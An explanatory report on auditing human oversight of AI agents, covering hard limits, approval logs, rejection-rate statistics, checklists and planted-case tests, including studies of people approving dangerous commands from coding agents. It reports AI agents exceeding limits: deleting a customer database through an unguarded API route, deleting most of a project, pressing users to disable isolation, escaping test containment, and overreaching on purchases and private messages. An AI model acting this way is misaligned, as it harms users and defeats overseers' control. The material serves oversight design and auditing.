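An organisation can go further and remove a permission. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that many US banks give certain AI tools only limited, read-only access to customers' accounts. An agent with read-only access can't make a payment, so no one has to catch a bad payment. For people who want an agent to buy things, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on advice to open a separate account with a limited balance. If the agent has no access to other funds or credit, that balance is the most it can spend.

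Another option is to delay irreversible actions so that they can be canceled. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying all deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel them.

These limits differ from oversight because a cap works without anyone watching the agent. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises earlier work for failing to distinguish oversight from control. An organisation that distinguishes the two can honestly say that it has strong control over its agent but no proof of oversight.

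### What hard limits leave open

The argument holds only if the system enforces the limit. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a $2 million limit on the positions in one of its accounts. In August 2012 a faulty program sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, found that the firm had not connected the limit to any automatic control that would stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions grow, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. In effect, the limit relied on human oversight that had not been tested.

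The system also has to enforce the limit on every route the agent can take. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when the agent deleted PocketOS's database, but only those made through its website. The agent sent its command through a programming interface, where deletion was immediate. At the refund shop, an engineer should check whether the agent can get around the cap by issuing store credit, sending replacement goods or using a second payment provider.

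Some controls that sound absolute still depend on detection. Claude Code has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, but a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, has to recognise the action first. Anthropic acknowledges that, for this reason, its automated checking does not eliminate risk. Cutting off network access does not depend on detection, but engineers still have to test that no connection remains. Mint lists several cases from 2026 in which AI models reached outside systems from test environments meant to contain them.

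Even a well-enforced limit restricts only the harm it measures. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken order, according to Global Trading, but the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* found that the London system had no hard block on an order's total value, though a Citigroup desk in New York had one. Read-only access has a similar gap because it prevents payments but still lets the agent see the customer's transactions. A computer scientist told the Los Angeles Times that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

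The shop's daily cap also doesn't stop small improper refunds that continue steadily, and lowering it enough to do so would be impractical. To keep losses under $100,000 over 260 working days with the cap alone, the shop would have to set it at about $385 a day, barely enough for one large refund. A rule in the payment system that no order can be refunded for more than its purchase price would help more, because it limits each refund instead of the total, though it would still allow a refund for a returned box of stones.

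Delays are weaker than caps because they only work if somebody notices the problem in time. PocketOS found out quickly because its customers could no longer use their bookings. If an agent deleted an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year, the 48 hours would pass and the data would be gone. A delay helps most where harm is obvious to someone other than the overseer.

Hard limits also get in the way of useful work, so people loosen them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of a computer as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. If management raises a cap whenever the agent reaches it, the cap soon limits very little.

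### When an organisation can run an agent without proof

The hard-limits argument is stronger for some harms than for others, which suggests a rule. An organisation may run an agent without proof that oversight works if tested limits outside the agent's control keep the worst total harm possible before a fixed deadline to a level that a responsible person has agreed to accept. If no limit covers a serious harm, the organisation should either remove the permission that makes the harm possible or prove that oversight works before running the agent.

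| Safeguard | Harms for which it can justify running the agent | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Removed permission | Any harm that requires the permission, including irreversible harm | While the permission stays removed on every route |
| Hard cap | Losses that the cap counts and the organisation can afford or repair | Until the maximum possible loss reaches the accepted amount |
| Delay or undo | Harm that someone other than the overseer would notice in time | A short trial with a fixed end date |
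| Log review, reconciliation or second approval | None by itself until someone has tested it | No time until then; afterwards, as long as the test results support |

For a cap, the deadline is the loss management will accept divided by the daily cap. Suppose the shop's management agrees to risk $150,000 while it tests the reviewer. With the present cap of $90,000, total losses could reach that amount on the second day. With the $9,000 cap of a small trial, management has 16 full working days. If the test needs six weeks, or 30 working days, the cap must fall to $5,000. The deadline also limits losses from small improper refunds, since all improper refunds together cannot exceed the cap multiplied by the number of days.

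This calculation treats every refund as a loss, which is pessimistic because most refunds will be proper. But the cap counts all refunds alike, so it can't guarantee a smaller loss. To justify a longer trial, the shop would need a tested control that separates proper refunds from improper ones, such as holding each refund until the parcel arrives.

The same division doesn't work for a home address or a patient's records, where even one disclosure may be too many. The agent should have no access to such information, or no way to send it out, until the organisation has shown that its overseer catches these disclosures.

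Missing the deadline should have consequences. According to an NRC document that reproduces its recommendations, GAO advised the NRC to define how long a compensatory measure may last, set the limit for important measures by their safety significance, and draw up a plan with deadlines for resolving them. For an AI agent, the period should also end early if the model changes or the agent gains a new tool. If the shop reaches day 16 without a test result, the agent should stop paying refunds, and staff should issue them by hand until the result is in.

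## What approval records and checklists can and cannot show

While the shop prepares to test its refund reviewer, the auditor can ask for records about her. The shop has a policy that requires human review, a certificate from her training course and a log of her approvals. Management has used the log to calculate how often she rejects a refund and how long each review takes.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
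|---|---|---|
| Policy | Management required a review of refunds above $200 | Whether anyone carries it out |
| Training record | The reviewer completed a course | Whether she uses what she learned |
| Approval log | Someone using her account approved a refund at a certain time | What she looked at and whether the refund was proper |
| Rejection or override rate | She refuses some refunds | Whether she refuses the right ones |
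| Review time | She spent no longer than this on a refund | Whether she was paying attention |

An approval record may not show whether the reviewer made up her own mind or why she agreed, as an article on Mondaq about AI governance points out.

The auditor also has to check the log itself. When a control relies on reports from a computer system, the PCAOB expects auditors to test whether those reports are complete and accurate. A refund that skipped review may have no entry in the approval log. The auditor should therefore start from the payment provider's list of refunds above $200 and look for a matching approval for each.

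### What a rejection rate reveals

Suppose the log is complete and the reviewer has rejected 3% of the refunds she saw. Management may take this as a sign that she is paying attention. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, *s* her catch rate and *f* her false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests she wrongly rejects. Her rejection rate *r* is then

*r* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

The first term counts the harmful requests she rejects and the second counts the harmless ones. The log contains only their sum.

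Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, so π = 0.5%. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and wrongly rejects 2.5% of harmless ones rejects 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.025, or 2.99%, of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful requests, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, and wrongly rejects 2.95% of harmless ones rejects almost the same share, 0.005 × 0.136 + 0.995 × 0.0295, or 3.00%.

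| Expected results for 100,000 requests | Reviewer with *s* = 100% | Reviewer with *s* = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 500 | 500 | 68 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 99,500 | 2,488 | 2,935 |
| All rejections | 2,988 | 3,003 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 432 |

The shop's reviewer would need almost four years to see 100,000 refunds. Even then, the two rejection totals would differ by only 15, while chance alone gives each total a standard deviation of about 54. A longer log wouldn't solve the problem either, because the auditor would still have only one number and three unknowns. For example, if the second reviewer's false alarm rate were 2.93%, the two rejection rates would be practically identical.

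An auditor can use a reviewer's rejection rate to set an upper limit on her catch rate. The harmful requests she rejects can't outnumber all her rejections, so she catches at most *r*/π of them, where *r* is the share of requests she rejects and π is the share that are harmful. If she rejected only 0.1% of requests and 0.5% were harmful, she caught at most a fifth of the harmful ones. To use this limit, the auditor needs a reliable minimum for π, perhaps from the warehouse's records of parcels that never came back. At a rejection rate of 3%, the limit is useless unless more than 3% of requests are harmful. The auditor can therefore use the rejection rate to prove that a reviewer is poor, but can't use it to prove that she is good unless she rejects nearly everything.

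The auditor can learn more by checking whether the rejections were right. In the example, 17% of the first reviewer's rejections were of harmful requests, compared with 2% of the second's. But an excellent reviewer at a shop with very honest customers could also score 2%. If only 68 requests in 100,000 were harmful and she caught them all, she would get the same result. To rule this out, the auditor has to look for harmful requests among the approvals, and even with the weaker reviewer, only about one approved request in 225 is harmful.

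Trends in the rejection rate are also hard to interpret. Suppose the rate falls from 3% to 1%, but only 0.5% of requests were harmful to begin with. Improvement in the agent can then explain at most half a percentage point of the fall. The rest must come from the reviewer rejecting fewer harmless requests, which may be because she has learned to recognise them or because she has stopped checking requests carefully.

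### Approval figures from Claude Code

Anthropic published figures in August 2026 on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate to suggest that many users click through reflexively, although it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate can't support that inference by itself, because it means 3% were rejected, and the perfect reviewer and the poor one both rejected 3%. The planted commands are much stronger evidence of reflexive clicking.

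An earlier Anthropic article reported an approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the rejection rate has since fallen by more than half. Either a better agent or less careful users could explain that drop.

We can infer from the rejected plans that users don't simply approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. The rejections are weaker evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that users read plans more carefully than commands. A user may reject a harmless plan because she wants the work done another way, and that probably happens much more often than an agent proposes a dangerous command. Users would then reject far more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

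The firmest conclusion comes from the 25% of sessions in which prompts are skipped, because nobody approves individual actions there, however careful the user is. If harmful actions were spread evenly over all sessions and users caught 13.6% of them wherever prompts were on, prompts would stop only about 10% of all harmful actions. The true figure could be higher or lower. For example, it would be higher if people skip prompts mainly for low-risk work.

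In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, so approval rates don't include those commands. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because an interpreter can run almost any program.

Users who skip prompts may still be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a separate Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people in that study with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. An auditor who saw only the approval log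 might conclude that these people had stopped overseeing the agent, when some had switched to watching it and interrupting. But a count of interruptions, like a count of rejections, leaves out the harmful actions that nobody stopped.

### Why people approve or switch prompts off

Repetition is one reason people approve requests without reading them carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another said they read nothing when there were three hours left to deliver the work.

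People tend to overstate their own care, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than reported. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The sample is too small for a reliable percentage, but the gap between three in 16 and nearly half is a reason not to accept reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they read.

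Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Their warning applies to auditors too. If the refund reviewer has approved 500 claims for damaged shoes in a row, she may have judged each one or stopped reading them after the tenth.

Approval prompts can also give users too little information to judge a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code is in the file.

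Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could be made to do so. They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompts were uninformative; some reports involved both. People rarely post about a prompt that worked, so these numbers are more useful for showing how review fails and can't show how often it does.

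Some users switch protection off because it gets in their way. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that run commands in an isolated environment. When legitimate work fails there, the agents ask the user to run it again without isolation, and after enough of these requests, users disable the isolation entirely. One person turned off a coding tool's delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

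Users can sensibly pay little attention to routine prompts if they save their attention for risky ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. If they actually do so, a high approval rate could hide careful review of risky requests.

An experiment gives some reason to doubt that approval records show effective oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and arranging travel. One group approved or denied every action, another relied on an automated check that asked about doubtful actions, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. They report that the standing rules blocked less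 overreach than either alternative. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the assistant overreached, so these failures would look like completed reviews in an approval log.

### Checklists and empirical tests

An auditor who can learn little about the catch rate from a log may turn to a checklist of what good oversight requires. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with direct tests as ways to check the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Their position paper offers arguments but no new data.

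Its sample checklist items are simple: someone has told the overseer that people tend to trust AI outputs too much, she has had training on what the system can and can't do, and there is a stop button. An auditor could tick them all for the refund reviewer in an afternoon. Langer, Lazar and Baum object that the auditor would then be assuming the oversight is effective without having checked. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete list, since it might have to cover everything from the overseer's skills to the longest shift she should work.

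In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output, to see which helps overseers more.

Langer, Lazar and Baum acknowledge that someone with training in psychology or in how people use computers has to plan and interpret a study of oversight, and that a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. The results may not carry over to other settings, because a person watching an autonomous vehicle has to stay alert for hours, while someone overseeing a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff. Some requirements, such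 as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

How much time and money this takes depends on the task. At the shop, the order history and warehouse records usually show whether a refund is proper. Sixty invented claims at three minutes each would take three hours of the reviewer's time, and someone would also have to write them. A hospital whose doctors disagree about what its agent should have done would need much more time and money.

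Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give clear results even when the reviewer misses most improper refunds. It would be safer for the organisation to test the overseer whenever a missed action could do serious harm, even if every box is ticked.

The checklist is still worth doing first, because a single "no" can be enough to show that a control doesn't work. If the reviewer can't refuse a refund, she can't stop improper ones, so there is no need to test whether she does.

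The paper also warns that an organisation can in hindsight defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible. Management can guard against this by writing down, before a test, the catch rate it would accept and what it will do if the reviewer falls short.

### What records can prove

Records are strongest as evidence that a review didn't happen. If the payment provider lists a $400 refund and the shop has no approval dated before the payment, nobody reviewed that refund in time. Similarly, a settings file that lets an agent run any shell command without asking is good evidence that nobody approved its commands one by one. An auditor can report either finding without knowing how skilled the reviewer is.

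Review times can show that a review was too short to include the required steps. The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to flag claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis on an approved list. The program was much simpler than an AI agent, but company doctors had to sign off the denials, so their role resembled a reviewer's. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches and never saw patients' records.

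Even without the timings, the number of denials is evidence that the reviews were brief. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would allow less than ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days. Cigna kept these counts and sent its doctors a monthly scorecard, so it had the evidence long before any journalist did.

Cigna disputes this account and calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The court has let two of the patients' three claims go ahead. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties were still questioning witnesses that August, and the patients had not yet filed their argument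 for a class action.

The dispute is partly about what the review was meant to include. A doctor might compare two codes in a second or two, but nobody can read a patient's file in that time. An auditor needs to know which steps were required before calling a review too short. Review times also can't show how many denials were wrong. At least one was. Cigna had refused to cover a $350 blood test, but paid for it after an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary.

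Records can also reveal that the wrong person did the review. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud* reports that one employee at the American audit firm used several usernames to sign off all the papers for an audit within seconds. The SEC found that the firm's papers also described planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that the responsible partner and a second reviewer had approved the work. Anyone who checked only that each paper was signed would have found nothing wrong. At the shop, the auditor can compare the approvals with the staff rota and the login records, and ask about any that came from the reviewer's account while she was on holiday.

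Approval times can reveal reviews that were too short to be careful, but they can't show that a longer review was careful. If a refund stayed open on the screen for four minutes, the reviewer may have spent that time considering it, or she may have been away from her desk. If management announces a minimum review time, she can meet it by waiting before she clicks. The auditor should therefore collect the old timestamps before anyone tells the reviewer that they matter.

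## Testing human reviewers with planted cases

The auditor can find out what share of improper refunds the reviewer stops by planting some in the reviewer's queue. Planted cases are harmful or faulty actions that someone inserts, with no real effect, to see whether the overseer catches them. The auditor knows the right answer to each one because she made it, but she doesn't know it for the thousands of approvals in the log.

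Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted cases, and a hospital study shows how to do this without disturbing ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the daily work of 14 radiologists who screen for breast cancer. All the radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted image.

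### How to run the test

Suppose the auditor wants to plant 60 improper refunds above $200 over 60 working days. The right number depends on how precise an answer she needs, but the steps are the same for any number.

1. Name the harm. The auditor writes down what makes a refund improper and what counts as a catch. If the reviewer approves a claim and adds a note that it looks odd, that is a miss, because the money has gone.
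2. Build improper cases with a certain answer. Evans and colleagues used cancers that later tests had confirmed, including some that an earlier radiologist had overlooked. The shop can adapt refunds that it later found to be fraudulent, and should vary their type and difficulty. The auditor also checks that the telltale sign is somewhere the reviewer can see it. Otherwise a miss reveals a fault in the screen and not in the reviewer.
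3. Build a harmless look-alike for each improper case. In an improper claim, the customer's photo of a torn coat might show a different coat from the one on the order. In the look-alike, it is the right coat in poor light. Without look-alikes, a reviewer who refuses everything odd would get a perfect score.
4. Keep the reviewer blind. She may know that the shop runs tests, but not which claims belong to them. Evans and colleagues gave each image a fictitious name, date of birth and identity number, and kept the true year of birth so that the patient's age would fit the image.
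5. Insert the cases slowly into normal work. If one in 200 real claims is improper, adding one improper claim and one look-alike a day raises the share of improper claims from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The hospital's planted images raised the share with cancer by a similar factor, from about 0.3% to 1%.
6. Make sure nothing harmful runs. The payment system has to recognise planted claims and discard them after the reviewer decides, before any money moves. An engineer should test this first in a copy of the system. At the hospital, a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report on a planted image learned at that point that it was a test.
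7. Record each decision, how long it took, which records the reviewer opened and how many claims she had already handled that day. The last figure shows whether her attention fades.
8. Count catches and false alarms separately.

At three minutes a claim, the test takes six minutes of the reviewer's day. Most of the work is preparing the cases. Each one needs a customer, an order and a delivery record that agree with one another, and someone has to keep all three out of the shop's accounts. Evans and colleagues found this laborious, but suggested that a hospital could make it routine and use it for audits.

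### Sensitivity and response bias

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose three reviewers each decide 60 improper claims and 60 look-alikes.

| Reviewer | Improper claims refused | Look-alikes refused | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Bea | 30 (50%) | 3 (5%) | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Cleo | 48 (80%) | 30 (50%) | 0.84 | −0.42 |

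The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily they report one of them. The theory assumes that a reviewer feels some suspicion about every claim and, on average, more about improper ones. Her levels of suspicion for proper and improper claims overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she refuses. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. Response bias is the position of her threshold, and a higher *c* means she must be more suspicious before she refuses.

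With *s* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*s*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For Ana, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, so *d′* is 1.68 and *c* is zero.

Ana catches far more improper claims than Bea because Bea wants more proof before she refuses one. The two are almost equally good at telling improper claims from proper ones, so more training in spotting fraud is unlikely to help Bea much. It might help to find out whether she is avoiding complaints or paperwork. Cleo has the same catch rate as Ana but gets it by refusing half of the harmless look-alikes. If her manager told her to refuse less, she would miss more fraud, so she needs better information or training.

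In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where the tester first has to choose a standard of fairness. Two auditors with different standards could therefore give the same reviewer different scores on planted cases.

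The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If approving a fraudulent claim costs the shop $300 and refusing an honest one costs $30 in staff time and goodwill, the reviewer should refuse whenever she thinks the chance of fraud is above 30/330, or about 9%. Few people would naturally refuse a claim they think is probably honest, so a manager who wants that threshold has to ask reviewers to use it.

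Look-alikes are harder to judge than ordinary claims, so the reviewer's false alarm rate on them overstates how often the reviewer refuses honest customers. The auditor can better estimate how often that happens by combining the rejection rate in the log with her estimate of the catch rate. If the estimated catch rate is 80%, 0.5% of claims are improper, and the reviewer rejects 3% of all claims, then the reviewer wrongly refuses about 2.6% of proper claims.

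The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width. This may not hold, so the auditor should always report the plain rates as well. The formulas also give an infinite *d′* for a perfect score, such as catching all 60, so researchers commonly count 59.5 catches instead.

### Why rare cases are easier to miss

If an auditor gives the reviewer all 120 cases in one afternoon, the test will probably overstate the share the reviewer would catch in normal work, because people find a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common.

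Evans and colleagues measured this with the same images in both settings. In ordinary work, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in one session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

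These rates give a *c* of 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists needed more evidence to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Sensitivity also seems to have been lower in ordinary work, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

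A larger body of research also found a shift in the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for rare and for common targets. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.80. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

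People also search less thoroughly when threats are rare. They look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019). For the refund reviewer, the equivalent would be opening fewer records before she approves. The auditor can check this in the data from step 7.

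All these studies are about images, and refund claims are mostly text, so the size of the effect may differ. It is safer to test the reviewer under her normal working conditions. A classroom test can show whether she knows what fraud looks like, but to measure her catch rate, the auditor has to mix planted claims into her real work, at about one per hundred real claims, and wait for her to reach them.

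### Airport screening

Airports test their screeners every day with threat image projection. A computer adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The added images also give screeners something to find and feedback on their performance, which real threats almost never provide.

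Screeners catch about 80% to 90% of the projected threats, but these may be easier to catch than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

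Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. It is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in a separate certification test. Similarly, a reviewer at the refund shop who catches 88% of clumsy fakes may catch far fewer skilful frauds, but she is probably still better than a colleague who catches 60% of the same fakes.

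The screeners found fault with 65% of the images in which the computer placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those in which it placed the threat inside a bag. The researchers advise airports to put more of the planted threats in bags, but not all of them, since screeners might then stop paying attention to trays. Similarly, if the shop plants only claims about coats, its reviewer may learn to look hard only at coats.

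A testing programme can also stop working without anyone noticing. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) examined how the US Transportation Security Administration tested screeners. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent the agency no results from projected images. Some had turned projection off because new X-ray machines couldn't run the software, so their screeners weren't tested this way. The agency had no process for checking which airports had reported.

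The TSA also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden objects through checkpoints. Screeners did worse when a contractor ran similar tests at 40 airports than when local TSA staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A shop that reviews refund claims can disguise a customer more easily, but if the reviewer's supervisor writes the fake claims, the reviewer may recognise the style or hear about the test.

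To keep its test images useful, the TSA may replace those that nearly everyone catches, and it reviews those that many screeners miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. An auditor who does this should keep some cases unchanged from year to year, or she won't be able to tell whether the reviewer has improved or the test has become easier.

### A planted command in 1,053 sessions

The largest of these tests on people supervising an AI agent is the experiment mentioned earlier, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved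 it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

The classifier that replaces the user's approval in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it let through. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

The experiment follows most of the steps for a good test. The testers did not know about the planted command, which arrived among ordinary prompts and could do no harm. With so many testers, the result could be off by chance by only about two percentage points either way. These testers were very poor overseers in this setting.

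The figure is harder to interpret outside the experiment. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted it, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show how reliable any individual is. About one tester in seven may read every prompt and be able to catch nearly everything, or every tester may notice about one dangerous command in seven. The difference matters to an employer because in the first case it could look for careful reviewers and give them the job. The vendor would have had to plant several commands in each person's work to tell which explanation is right.

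The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, or like people learning that prompts are nearly always safe, though testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in the late group. If the vendor picked the moment at random, after a set number of prompts, the fall would be strong evidence that review gets worse as a session goes on.

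Most importantly, Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be zero, and they could have been refusing at random. If they refused only 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts, *d′* would be about 0.8. That would still be poor, but it would mean the testers were reading at least some of the prompts. The classifier's 89% also needs a false alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

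Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for many customers. Choosing commands that were easy to recognise as dangerous could have inflated the classifier's score. That is a less likely explanation for the testers' low score, because such commands should have helped them too.

The refund reviewer may do better than the testers because she can consult order histories and refusing bad claims is her job, whereas a programmer sees a prompt as an interruption. The shop could find out at modest cost by running a similar test with its own staff.

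### Testing ways to improve review

Planted cases can also show whether changing the reviewer's job helps. Two experiments from 2026 used them to compare ways of asking people for permission, one by changing when people decide and the other by changing what they see.

The first is Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which used the simulated day of 18 actions mentioned earlier. The participants had no professional background in software. Their instructions required 11 of the assistant's actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

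| How participants gave permission | Participants | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| Decided on actions that an automated check referred to them | 44 | 53.9% |
| Wrote four standing rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the automated check (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who decided on every action allowed 94% of the required actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

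The standing rules failed mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions the assistant asked about. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions without stopping any required action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. For the refund shop, a firm rule against refunds without a returned parcel would probably work better than a rule telling the reviewer to think about such refunds.

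Cutting out harmless prompts didn't obviously help either. The automated check passed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. People who saw only those ten approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who saw all 18 actions, though the difference could be due to chance. An organisation that plans to help its reviewers by sending them fewer cases should test whether it works.

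Overreach in this experiment isn't always harmful. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. A stricter measure uses the participants' own standards. Before the simulated day, they judged examples of what the assistant might do. The assistant later asked people with standing rules about 56 overreach actions they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control.

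The day was a simulation with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without them, with a gap of 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) from the group that decided on every action.

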